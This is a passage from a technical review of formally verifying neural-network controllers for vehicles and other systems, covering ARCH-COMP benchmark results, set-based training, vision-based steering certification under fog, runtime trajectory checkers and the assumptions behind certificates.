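As with any "unknown" verdict, failure to find a certificate doesn't mean the system is unsafe. For example, the car with the slanted invariant set may start in the middle of its lane with a heading of 0.05 radians. Its sideways speed is then 1.5 metres per second, three times the set's limit there, so this start lies outside the set. But if the controller's command is capped at 0.05 radians per second, the car drifts 0.75 metres and returns to the centre without leaving its lane.

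Loose bounds and poor training can also make a proof fail when a valid certificate exists. In one of the two safe collision-avoidance cases, Teuber and colleagues got false counterexamples until they tested them against the exact condition. Kong and colleagues' initially trained functions V each violated the conditions at some sampled states, but adjusting only the last layer fixed this in every case, with no change to the system.

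Most of these methods need more computation as the number of state variables grows. Cells must cover the whole state space, and in Kong and colleagues' tests each added variable multiplied the number of cells by 6 to 12. The number of corner checks for contraction doubles with each added variable, as does the number of corners of a box-shaped buffer. Harapanahalli and Coogan handled a system with 56 variables by fixing the shape of the set in advance and checking only its sides. Because the shape is fixed, their method can fail even when a set of a different shape would be invariant.

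## How deep a network and how long a run can be certified

Tools that verify a network on its own have proved or disproved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but the networks in closed-loop proofs are far smaller. The best evidence on the current limits comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that runs several tools on the same problems and the same computer.

### Four tools and 12 benchmarks

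In July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported results for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks, some of which contain several claims. All four tools ran on a server with a 64-core processor, and each verdict was "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The teams could choose different settings for each benchmark and decide how to split the starting set, so the running times don't include the expert work of making those choices.

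No controller had more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The controller with 12 inputs flies a simple model of an airplane. Three tools refuted the claim about it in under seven seconds each, since a refutation only has to enclose one bad run. The simple car's controller, which has 500 neurons in a single hidden layer, is among the largest networks in a successful proof.

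CORA attempted the most claims, of which it proved 14, refuted seven and left two open. The table gives the results for some of the benchmarks. The fifth column is the number of hidden layers times the number of control periods, because a network with three hidden layers that runs 50 times acts like 150 nonlinear layers in a row, with the plant's equations between runs.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control periods | Layers × periods | Result |
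|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 | 50 | 250 | Four proofs, 0.1–3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 | 50 | 150 | Two proofs, 33 and 3,466 seconds; one "unknown" |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 | 40 | 80 | Two "unknown" |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 3 | 20 | 60 | Three proofs, 3–66 seconds |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 | 30 | 60 | Two proofs, 135 and 412 seconds |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | 4 | 2 | 30 | 60 | Four proofs, 2–33 seconds |
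| Simple car | 4 | 1 | 50 | 50 | Three proofs, 7–11 seconds |

The previous year's competition, which Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP25 category report*, used the same benchmarks and hardware. The verdicts of the four tools that took part in both years hardly changed. The main difference was that JuliaReach became faster. For example, its time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. Its developers had rewritten their Taylor model software, partly because changes to the Julia language had slowed the old version, so some of the gain may only recover lost speed.

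### Depth

The number of layers, even multiplied by the number of control periods, is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to certify. The cruise control problem has the highest product in the table, and all four tools proved its claim within seconds. The docking problem has a third of that product and remains unsolved.

In a ReLU network, only a layer's unstable neurons loosen the bounds, and the simple car's controller had very few of them. Much larger networks may not have so few, and the competition includes no networks that would test this.

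### Number of control periods

In the CartPole benchmark, which uses 0.02-second control periods, the pole starts up to 0.1 radians from upright and must stay within 0.001 radians of upright from second 8 to second 10. The enclosure of the angle must therefore become 100 times narrower over 400 control periods, an average reduction of about 1.1% per period.

A small amount of looseness per period can prevent this. Suppose the true set of angles shrinks by 5% per period. If the analysis widens its enclosure by 4% each time, the enclosure still shrinks by 1.2% per period, which is just enough. If the analysis widens it by 6%, the enclosure grows by 0.7% per period and ends up 16 times as wide as at the start.

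A smaller starting set helps because the error from nonlinear terms shrinks faster than the set's width. CORA reduced the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the original volume, and the proof still took 227 seconds.

In a longer run, anyone else who acts on the system also makes more choices. In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, the pilot responds to new advice every second for ten seconds and can often choose among three accelerations, so there can be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The tools used a fixed rule for the pilot instead, such as always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, the safety claim holds under the first rule but not the second, so a proof under one rule doesn't cover every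 pilot.

### State variables and the size of the starting set

Six of the quadrotor's 12 state variables, three for position and three for velocity, are uncertain at the start. CROWN-Reach cut each position range into eight parts and one velocity range into two to get its 1,024 pieces. If all six ranges had needed eight parts, the proof would have involved 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days at the same rate.

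JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor claim only for a starting set one hundredth as wide as the original in each of the six uncertain variables. Covering the original set would take 10¹² boxes of that size, or about 300,000 years of computing at roughly ten seconds per box. CORA proved the claim for the full set in 33 seconds, so the difficulty depends heavily on how a tool represents its sets.

The number of state variables matters less than the number of ranges a tool has to split. DiffReach computed enclosures for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in a fraction of a second, while the docking and CartPole problems have only four each.

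### The shape of the constraint

Most constraints in the competition have flat boundaries, such as a limit on an angle. In the docking problem, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. In metres and seconds, with position (s₁, s₂) and velocity (v₁, v₂), the constraint is

√(v₁² + v₂²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 √(s₁² + s₂²).

This nonlinear constraint can't fully explain the failures, although Sasaki and colleagues blame it for them. CORA's enclosures grew uncontrollably over the run, independently of the constraint, and JuliaReach proved that the same constraint held once the range of starting velocities was halved.

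The starting set is another possible explanation. It includes a state in which the spacecraft is 99 metres from the target and moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. The spacecraft weighs 12 kilograms, so a force of 0.09 newtons in the direction of travel would use up this margin in one second, and even a slightly loose bound on the thrust can make the proof fail. Halving the starting velocities makes the smallest margin at the start 28 times as large.

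### Training networks that are easier to certify

The navigation benchmark tests how much the training method can help verification. A robot has to drive around a square obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The benchmark includes two controllers with the same layers and number of neurons, one trained in the standard way and the other trained on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

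The training method comes from Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning normally improves a controller by trying out single commands and rewarding good results. The set-based version works as follows:

1. Surround the current state with a small box that represents measurement errors.
2. Pass the whole box through the network to get an enclosure of the possible commands.
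3. Carry out the command at the centre of this enclosure and record the reward.
4. Adjust the weights to increase the expected reward and make the enclosure smaller.

The last step tightens the bounds, but it also makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the state. The true reachable sets shrink too, so the robot itself behaves differently.

In tests by Wendl and colleagues, the set-trained controllers could be verified with up to nine times as much uncertainty about the state as other controllers. Training on individual worst-case inputs, a common way to make networks robust, helped controllers resist the kind of attack used in that training, but it did not improve their proven worst-case performance over that of standard controllers.

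CORA's 180-fold speed-up may be unusually large because CORA's developers also developed the training method, and both use the same kind of sets. Other tools also ran faster on the set-trained controller, CROWN-Reach by a factor of six and CLIPPER, which comes from a different group, by a factor of eight in discrete time.

A set-trained controller for a quadrotor that moves only up and down climbed more slowly and reached its target height later than a standard one. Set-trained controllers can also perform worse than standard ones when there is little or no measurement error. Training took just under twice as long as standard training, or roughly five times as long when sets were also passed through the network that estimates future rewards. Training on sets doesn't guarantee safety, so the finished controller still needs a proof. For a simulated hopping robot, Wendl and colleagues could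 only test robustness with attacks, because current verification tools don't support its dynamics.

Their training penalizes wide enclosures of single commands. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) instead computes reachable sets of the closed loop in every training iteration and rewards the network when these sets reach the goal or avoid obstacles. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes similar training with DiffReach that begins with short runs and gradually lengthens them. Over a full-length run, an untrained network would probably produce enclosures too large to guide training.

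### Distilling a large network into a small one

When a network (the teacher) is too large to verify, engineers can train a smaller one (the student) to imitate it, which is called distillation. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) proposed using distillation to produce networks that engineers can verify before deployment. If the vehicle uses the student, the certificate applies directly to the network in use, and any difference from the teacher affects only performance.

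Making the student smoother can help as much as making it smaller. *Cocktail* (2021) combines several existing controllers and distils the result into a student with a low Lipschitz constant. Methods based on Bernstein polynomials need more pieces or a higher degree when the constant is high. If the number of pieces per input is proportional to the Lipschitz constant, halving the constant of a five-input network divides the total number of pieces by 32.

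Certifying a teacher through its student is much harder. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues tried this in *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) for controllers that take images as input. They trained several small students that take the physical state instead of an image, and used POLAR to compute the students' reachable sets. They trained each student to reduce both its error and its Lipschitz constant. When these goals conflicted, they reduced the error in a direction that left the Lipschitz constant roughly unchanged.

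Geng and colleagues then had to bound the difference between teacher and student. Proving a bound would require searching all possible images, which they consider impractical, so they compared sampled runs and used conformal prediction. Suppose the student provably stays within 0.3 metres of its path, and with 95% probability a new run of the teacher stays within 0.2 metres of the student's run. The teacher then stays within 0.5 metres of the path with at least 95% probability. Although the student's bound is proven, the combined guarantee is statistical and applies to starting states drawn the same way as the samples.

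### Engineering limits or built-in growth

One explanation for these limits is that the tools are still immature and make poor use of modern hardware. Li and colleagues argue that exact solvers and semidefinite programming scale badly largely because they can't take advantage of graphics processors, while bound propagation can. Problems in verifying isolated networks that once took days now take seconds, which supports this view. If closed-loop verification speeds up in the same way, the open benchmarks should soon be solved, and tools should handle larger networks without special training.

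The nearly unchanged verdicts from 2025 to 2026 are weak evidence against this prediction, because one year is a short time and the competition server's published specifications don't list a graphics processor. But CLIPPER, which uses a graphics processor, also failed on the quadrotor and docking problems.

Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to an emergency brake whose much larger network processes generated camera images. An earlier analysis had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. The new analysis proved 1,116 of these safe, but 1,105 of those are safe whatever the network commands, because drag alone would stop the car in time. Only the other 11 required bounds on the network. The experiments took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

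The other explanation is that the growth is built into the problem. Schilling and Zimmermann's result that no algorithm can settle every claim about loops that run for unlimited time gives some support to this explanation. With a fixed number of steps and a linear plant, the loop is equivalent to one long ReLU network. An algorithm can then settle the question, but in the worst case the time that known methods take grows exponentially with the length of the run. Manganaris and colleagues suspect a fundamental conflict, because the complexity that makes learned robot controllers capable also makes it hard to establish confidence in them.

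If this explanation is right, faster computers will help very little. Suppose enclosures widen by 5% per control period and six starting ranges need cutting. A computer 100 times as fast can cut each range only about 2.15 times as finely, since 2.15⁶ is roughly 100. That offsets the growth over just 16 more periods. Halving the growth rate would roughly double the length of every run the tool can certify.

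The evidence so far fits this second prediction better, but it doesn't show that the growth is unavoidable. The theorems are about the worst possible networks, and engineers can choose which network to deploy. In the navigation benchmark, training changed verification time by up to a factor of 180 without changing the network's size. CORA's quadrotor result suggests that better ways to represent sets can also slow the growth.

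Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks and more complex plants, which would help test both explanations. If the limits are mainly due to engineering, better tools should make it possible to certify a network with ten times as many neurons for equally long runs. If the growth is inherent, larger networks will require smaller starting sets, shorter runs or more cautious controllers.

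## Certifying driving controllers

The cruise control from the 2026 competition is the easy driving controller to certify, and all four tools proved the claim about it within seconds. A network that steers from camera images lacks most of the features that make such fast proofs possible.

### What makes the cruise control easy

The network has only five inputs. Two are constant, and the other three are state variables or differences between them. The plant is almost linear, because its only nonlinear term, air drag, slows a car by just 0.05 metres per second squared. None of the four teams in the report by Sasaki and colleagues mentions having to split the starting set.

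The claim is also easy to satisfy. If the rear car holds its speed while the car ahead brakes, then even from the worst starting state it is still about 67 metres behind after five seconds, and the safe-distance rule requires only 52. Any controller that never commands an acceleration above 0.8 metres per second squared satisfies the claim, so a tight bound on the network's output could be enough to prove it.

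A longer run would be a harder test. If the rear car holds its speed, after five seconds it is going about 7 metres per second faster than the car ahead, and it would break the rule less than two seconds later. The five-second proofs are therefore weak evidence that the network brakes well.

### Modelling what the camera sees

A network N that steers from images receives thousands of pixel values, which depend on the vehicle's position. If P(x) is the camera image in state x, the command is N(P(x)), so a closed-loop proof needs an enclosure of all the images that can occur. According to Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, the basic obstacle is that no known equation turns a vehicle's state into a camera image of a complex scene.

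The simplest enclosure is a pixel ball, in which every pixel can vary independently by up to a fixed amount. When a car moves slightly to one side, a white lane marking can land on pixels that showed dark asphalt before. In a ball large enough to cover this change, every pixel can be anything from dark to white, so the ball also contains many images that no camera could take, and a network's output over it can be almost anything.

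*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead builds the image from separate objects that move in known ways. In a picture of a two-link arm, for example, the first link's pixels rotate with its joint, and the second link's pixels rotate and also shift with the end of the first link. For a range of joint angles, the program bounds each pixel by linear functions of the angles, combines the objects into one image and passes it through the network with CROWN. The resulting enclosure provably contains every possible next state.

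They tested the method on three simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images took 4 to 26 seconds per time step, and the enclosures stayed useful for several steps. The method requires dividing the scene into objects whose motion follows from the state, and this would be very difficult for a street with trees, shadows and other traffic.

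A learned image generator can handle scenes that are hard to divide. It is a neural network that turns a state into an image, so a verifier can bound the generator and the controller together. Earlier generators took random numbers as inputs to make their images more varied, and the verifier had to allow for every value of these numbers. Geng and colleagues left out these random inputs, which made the computed ranges of the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower on four simulated tasks.

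In one of these tasks, a car starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle, moving at about 6 metres per second, and must stop within 3.5 metres of it without touching it. The run lasts two seconds, and the controller reads 96 by 96 pixel grey images. After 800 seconds of computing, the best method had settled the claim for 44% of the starting set and left the rest unknown. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the generator and the controller rather than the car's motion.

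These certificates hold only for a loop that contains the generator. Runs with generated images differed from runs with the simulator's own images by an average of 4.45% of the state range, but this measurement doesn't prove a limit on the difference. Estornell and colleagues make the same objection to learned generators in general, because the resulting sets may not contain everything the real system can do.

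Some vehicles use a network only to estimate their position from an image, and a simple formula then computes the command. In that case, the verifier can leave out the image and treat the estimate as the true position plus a limited error. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) did this for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and set limits that contained 99.68% of them. With errors inside these limits, the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. With limits that contained 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway under the same controller. The error limits come from samples, so the result is not a proof about every image.

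### Blending clear and foggy images

Ghalan and colleagues model changes in visibility instead of changes in position. They work in the driving simulator CARLA, where they can take a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same camera position. For every strength s from 0 to 1, they define the image

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear).

The family of images runs from the clear image at s = 0 to the full-fog image at s = 1, with pixel-by-pixel blends in between. Its only unknown is s, however many pixels the image has, so CROWN can bound the steering command tightly. The same approach covers night and low sun.

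They had tried other approaches first. A standard formula for fog reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. A dataset of real photographs paired good and bad weather, but the two photographs in each pair came from separate drives, so the views didn't match exactly. CARLA's rain changes randomly over time, which a blend of two images can't represent.

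The networks steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 five times a second, while a separate controller holds the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour). The two roads are a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear images only and a wider one on a mix of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The two highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the two arterial ones have 50,944 and 101,888. Each learned to imitate a larger teacher network with about 107,000 neurons. When a network needed more capacity, they widened it, because extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide at the same number of neurons.

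The largest of these networks has at least about 100 times as many neurons as any controller in the closed-loop competition. The verifier can handle a network this large because it bounds the steering separately for each camera position and never feeds the command back into the car's motion, so looseness in the bounds doesn't build up from step to step.

### From lane width to a steering limit

Without a closed loop, Ghalan and colleagues need another way to relate steering errors to the car's position in its lane. They derive a limit as follows:

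1. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on each side.
2. A constant steering error δ turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L at the rate vδ/L, so its heading is off by vδt/L after t seconds.
3. The car moves sideways at v times this heading error. After T seconds, its offset is v²T²δ/(2L).
4. With v = 8.94, L = 3.005 and T = 1.85, the offset reaches 0.668 metres if δ is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

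T is the reaction horizon, the time for which a steering error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane.

At each of a series of poses (camera positions along the route), the verifier then divides the range of s into 16 intervals, bounds how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image, and keeps the worst result. The strength may differ from pose to pose. Ghalan and colleagues certify a network only if no combination of strengths pushes the average over all poses beyond the tolerance of 0.0120 in either direction. With only four intervals instead of 16, one case came out at 1.07 times the tolerance.

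The arterial road has 133 poses, so ten strengths at each would give 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier doesn't have to check them all. Each strength affects only its own pose, so the largest possible average deviation is the average of the largest deviation at each pose. This requires bounds on 133 × 16 = 2,128 intervals, which take a few minutes to compute on a graphics processor.

### Safe in full fog, unsafe in partial fog

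Ghalan and colleagues also drove each network for three laps in each condition. The table gives the verifier's verdict and the largest distance from the lane centre, which must not exceed 0.668 metres. The clear column has no verdict because the deviation from clear steering is zero there by definition.

| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
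| Highway, mixed | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 m | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

The verdicts match the driving in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial ones.

The central finding is that the worst case can lie between two conditions that both look safe. On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering deviation in full fog is 0.69 times the tolerance, so a check of full fog alone would have passed the network. At a fog strength of 0.41, the deviation rises to 1.01 times the tolerance and the network fails. The difference is larger in low sun, where the deviation is 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.60.

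### Weak points of the steering limit

This finding doesn't explain why the car left its lane. The laps took place in full fog, where the average deviation was within the tolerance, so by this measure the car should have stayed in its lane. The car also left its lane in low sun on both roads, although the average deviation was again within the tolerance. In at least three of the five cases where a network left its lane, the average deviation was within the tolerance for the conditions it drove in. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the two arterial failures to the intermediate strengths, but no lap included one.

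Averaging over the whole route probably accounts for part of this. Suppose the steering error is ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring poses (about three seconds of driving) and zero at the other 131. The average error is only 0.15 times the tolerance, but the car leaves its lane after about 0.6 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues reply that their first test, which used the single worst image, rejected networks that drove cleanly. A short error that soon reverses barely changes the car's path. An average over about two seconds would fit their derivation better, but with one pose every 1.6 seconds it would cover only one or two poses.

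The tolerance also lets the disturbance use up all 0.668 metres of free space in the lane. On the arterial road, the mixed-trained network drifts up to 0.40 metres off centre even in clear conditions, which leaves 0.27 metres. Using 0.27 metres in the derivation would cut the tolerance from 0.0120 to about 0.005. In low sun, this network used nearly all of the 0.668 metres and still received a certificate. Ghalan and colleagues measure deviations from clear steering to separate the effect of the disturbance from the network's ordinary errors, which the clear laps test. But a car can pass both tests and still leave its lane when the two errors add up.

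They fitted the reaction horizon of 1.85 seconds to the highway laps, using the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane, so the agreement on the highway is not an independent prediction. They respond that the highway verdicts stay the same over a 1.7-fold range of horizons, which includes the 1.5 seconds that surprised human drivers need to react. Because the tolerance depends on the square of the horizon, the verdicts hold over a nearly threefold range of tolerances and don't rely on fine tuning.

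The fog result on the arterial road is much more sensitive to the horizon. Shortening the horizon by about a hundredth of a second would lower the figure from 1.01 to 1. With a horizon of 1.5 seconds, the figure would be 0.66 for fog and 1.23 for low sun, so the low-sun result is the stronger evidence that the worst case can lie between tested points.

Blending a clear image with a foggy one also doesn't reproduce thinner fog. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. Suppose full fog leaves 50% of the contrast at 20 metres and 3% at 100 metres. Fog of half that density would leave 71% and 18%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images leaves 75% and 52%. Distant lane markings therefore have almost three times as much contrast in the blend. Ghalan and colleagues chose rendered images because their physical fog formula had misled the network, which is a good reason to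 trust the two ends of the range. They don't report comparing blends with rendered fog of intermediate density, although rendering a few such densities would be a simple test.

They also haven't driven the car at the strengths where the network fails, and they leave this for future work. The poses are a sample, one every 14 metres. The bounds cover every strength at each pose, but not the road between poses or the camera's view once the car has drifted to one side.

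### Why two networks that drove well were refused

On the arterial road, the mixed-trained network completed every lap in fog and at night, but the verifier certified neither case. Ghalan and colleagues found specific strengths of the fog and night effects for the individual poses at which the network's own output, averaged over the route, reaches 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times the tolerance in the opposite direction at night. These counterexamples show that the claim is false, so no sound method could certify it, however tight its bounds.

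The claim covers more kinds of fog than the laps tested. During a lap, the fog has the same strength everywhere, and no single strength takes this network outside the tolerance. The counterexamples vary the fog from pose to pose so that the steering errors add up in one direction. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to follow such a pattern for a whole lap. Requiring neighbouring poses to have similar fog strengths would make the claim more realistic, but the calculation would be harder because the verifier could no longer treat each pose separately.

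The network may still be less reliable than its clean laps suggest. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed networks for the same road and drove 83 laps with a stricter limit. None of the networks passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it. They attribute the difference between the roads to the corners, which are tighter on the arterial road (smallest radius 22 to 27 metres) than on the highway (45 to 63 metres).

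### Much larger driving models

Carmakers rarely publish the size of the networks in their vehicles, so the gap can't be measured exactly, but it is large. The four steering networks read one small image and control only the steering, at a fixed speed. Their teacher networks follow a design from 2016. Some newer driving systems use vision-language-action models, which take in images, describe the intended manoeuvre in words and output a trajectory. These models typically have billions of parameters, while the largest network in the verification competition has 138 million.

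*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of networks that turn sensor data into driving plans, concludes that the public evidence for their safety is still mainly benchmark results. The survey describes formal verification as much less developed and predicts that practical systems will need safeguards that monitor or restrict the network while the car is driving.

### Checking each planned trajectory at run time

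A car can check each trajectory that a network proposes before following it. The proof is then about the trajectory and not the network, so the network can be of any size. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe such a method:

1. Any planner, learned or not, proposes a trajectory.
2. The checker computes all the places that other road users could occupy at each moment if they obey the traffic rules.
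3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still avoid all these places and reach a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable spot.
4. It plans an emergency manoeuvre that starts at this point.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to that point. If it fails, the car keeps to the last plan that passed, including its emergency manoeuvre.

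For example, suppose two cars are driving at 15 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Each needs 14 metres to stop. If the front car brakes immediately, the rear car can continue at its current speed for 30 metres, or two seconds, and still stop in time. The checker therefore approves two seconds of normal driving followed by full braking. If the front car hasn't braked by the next check, the deadline for braking moves back, and the rear car never has to make the emergency stop.

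*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets out the proof by induction behind this approach. The car starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. By contrast, *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) notes that, for filters based on recorded data, it is hard to prove that a safe action will still exist when the car enters a situation unlike any in the data.

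The main drawback is the checker's caution, which increases when emergency braking is gentler. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs 3.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared and 6.9 seconds if it brakes half as hard. The range of positions that another car could reach by accelerating or braking grows roughly with the square of the time, so a longer stop makes the checker predict much larger occupied areas and reject more plans. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

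The strongest evidence for the method comes from tests with deliberately bad planners. Pek and Althoff gave a real BMW 7-series random steering and acceleration commands as its intended motion. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020) used a planner that was unaware of other traffic, and the car still executed only safe trajectories in critical urban situations. According to Scimex, a science news site, the researchers had recorded these situations in real traffic and replayed them to the algorithm. Recorded road users can't react to the car, so the replays don't show how others would respond to its emergency braking.

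Pek and colleagues call their guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. A driver who breaks the rules can still hit it. Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If a learned network does the detecting, justifying this assumption again requires proving something about camera images, which is difficult.

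Similar checks can also cover newer planners. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets and fail-safe plans to check the decisions of a large language model that drives a car. Other monitors give weaker assurance. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), for instance, checks whether a vision-language-action model's trajectory matches the model's own written description of the manoeuvre. A mismatch is a useful warning, but a dangerous trajectory can still match its description.

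A safe trajectory helps only if the car follows it, and closed-loop certificates for small networks can help establish that it will. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) leaves the large planner unverified and computes reachable sets for a small network that tracks its plans, with two hidden layers of eight neurons each. In a test on a real vehicle, a vision-language model supplied the plans, and the vehicle stayed inside the computed sets even though the small network had trained only on plans from a different kind of planner.

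*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) also deals with the trajectory-following controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system already used on real roads. It combines a formal proof about a model of the controller with monitoring of the actual software while it runs.

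## What a certificate assumes about the vehicle, the sensors and the arithmetic

Every certificate is conditional: if certain premises hold, the constraint holds. A claim about a real vehicle needs five of them:

1. The plant equations match the vehicle, up to a stated disturbance.
2. The error in the controller's measurements stays within a stated bound.
3. The declared set of starting states and conditions contains those that will occur.
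4. The controller reads the state and acts at the times given in the model.
5. The deployed code computes the function that the verifier analysed.

If a premise is false, the proof is still mathematically correct but does not apply to the vehicle. The vehicle may be safe anyway, just as it may be after an "unknown" verdict.

### Model error as a bounded disturbance

Plant equations leave out things like wind, worn tyres and heavy loads. Engineers usually allow for them by adding a disturbance d to the equations:

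x' = f(x, u) + d, with |d| ≤ D.

The proof then has to hold for every way in which d can vary over time within this limit.

The cruise control model, for example, assumes a flat road. A 5% downhill slope under the rear car adds 0.49 metres per second squared to its acceleration. If the controller doesn't respond, after five seconds the car has travelled 6.1 metres further than it would on a flat road and is 2.5 metres per second faster, which raises the required distance by 3.4 metres. The slope therefore uses up 9.6 of the roughly 15 metres to spare when the rear car holds its speed. A disturbance of just under 0.8 metres per second squared would use up the whole margin in the same time.

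Invariant sets also have to be larger to allow for disturbances. For the loop x' = −x + N(x) + d, with N(x) between −0.5 and 0.5 and |d| at most D, the interval [−r, r] is invariant if r is at least 0.5 + D. With D = 0.4, the smallest interval this argument can certify grows from ±0.5 to ±0.9.

The choice of tool can make a certificate more conservative still. Lin and colleagues use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the smallest safety margin that the worst disturbance and sensor error could cause from each point on a grid of states. They compared it with NNV, a toolbox that propagates sets, on a rover whose position estimate could be off by half a metre in each direction. The set of starting states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. However, the grid method is practical only for a few state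 variables, and its numerical solution approximates the true margin without guaranteeing a bound on it.

### Sensor error

The proof treats sensor error the same way. The controller receives x + e instead of x, and the proof covers every e within a limit. In the proof for the taxiing aircraft, the limits contained 99.68% of the errors measured on simulated images, so about one image in 300 produces an error outside them. If the controller used ten images a second and the errors were independent, 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one such image, and the proof wouldn't cover those runs. A single bad estimate probably wouldn't push the aircraft off the runway, but showing that would require a different proof. The original proof failed when the limits were slightly wider, but Lin and colleagues found controller settings that are safe with those wider limits, so a failed proof can guide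 a redesign.

Another of their examples is a lunar rover that drives in the dark at one metre per second. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres in each direction for every second since it last used its headlights. From each state, they compute how long the rover can safely drive without headlights, and it switches them on before that time runs out. They also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state. For many starts where the worst errors lead to a collision, the simulations produced none, because random errors partly cancel out instead of all pushing the same way. The proof covers the worst errors, so it is more thorough than sampling, but it is also cautious about sequences of errors that may never occur.

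### The declared set and the clock

The proof for the antibiotic controller in *Vancomycert* covers patients who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and have a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C. A doctor can easily see that it doesn't cover a 110-kilogram patient. Camera images have no such test. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the inputs a network will encounter usually have no precise definition. Most specifications instead use small regions around the training examples, and nothing guarantees that new images will fall inside them.

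The *Vancomycert* proof also requires that the effect of each dose has peaked before the patient receives the next one. If a nurse gives a dose too early, the controller measures a concentration that is still rising, and the total concentration can exceed the limit.

The usual sample-and-hold formula for vehicles applies each command at the instant of the sensor reading, although the computer needs time to calculate it. In this model, the car that steers only by its offset from the lane centre swings from side to side by a constant amount, but with a delay of a tenth of a second, the swings double in size about every 23 seconds. A tool can include a known delay by keeping the previous command as an extra state variable.

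### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers analyse a network in exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. A program that computes 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right gets 2, which is correct. If it starts with 16,777,216, adds 1 twice and then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0, because rounding removes each 1 as soon as it is added.

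Rounding can also destroy a property that a proof relies on. In exact arithmetic, the activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can decrease. It equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

Engineers often don't know the order in which a computer will add numbers. It can change with parallel execution, and some software chooses a different algorithm for the same layer depending on the workload. ONNX, the usual file format for passing networks to verifiers, doesn't specify the order.

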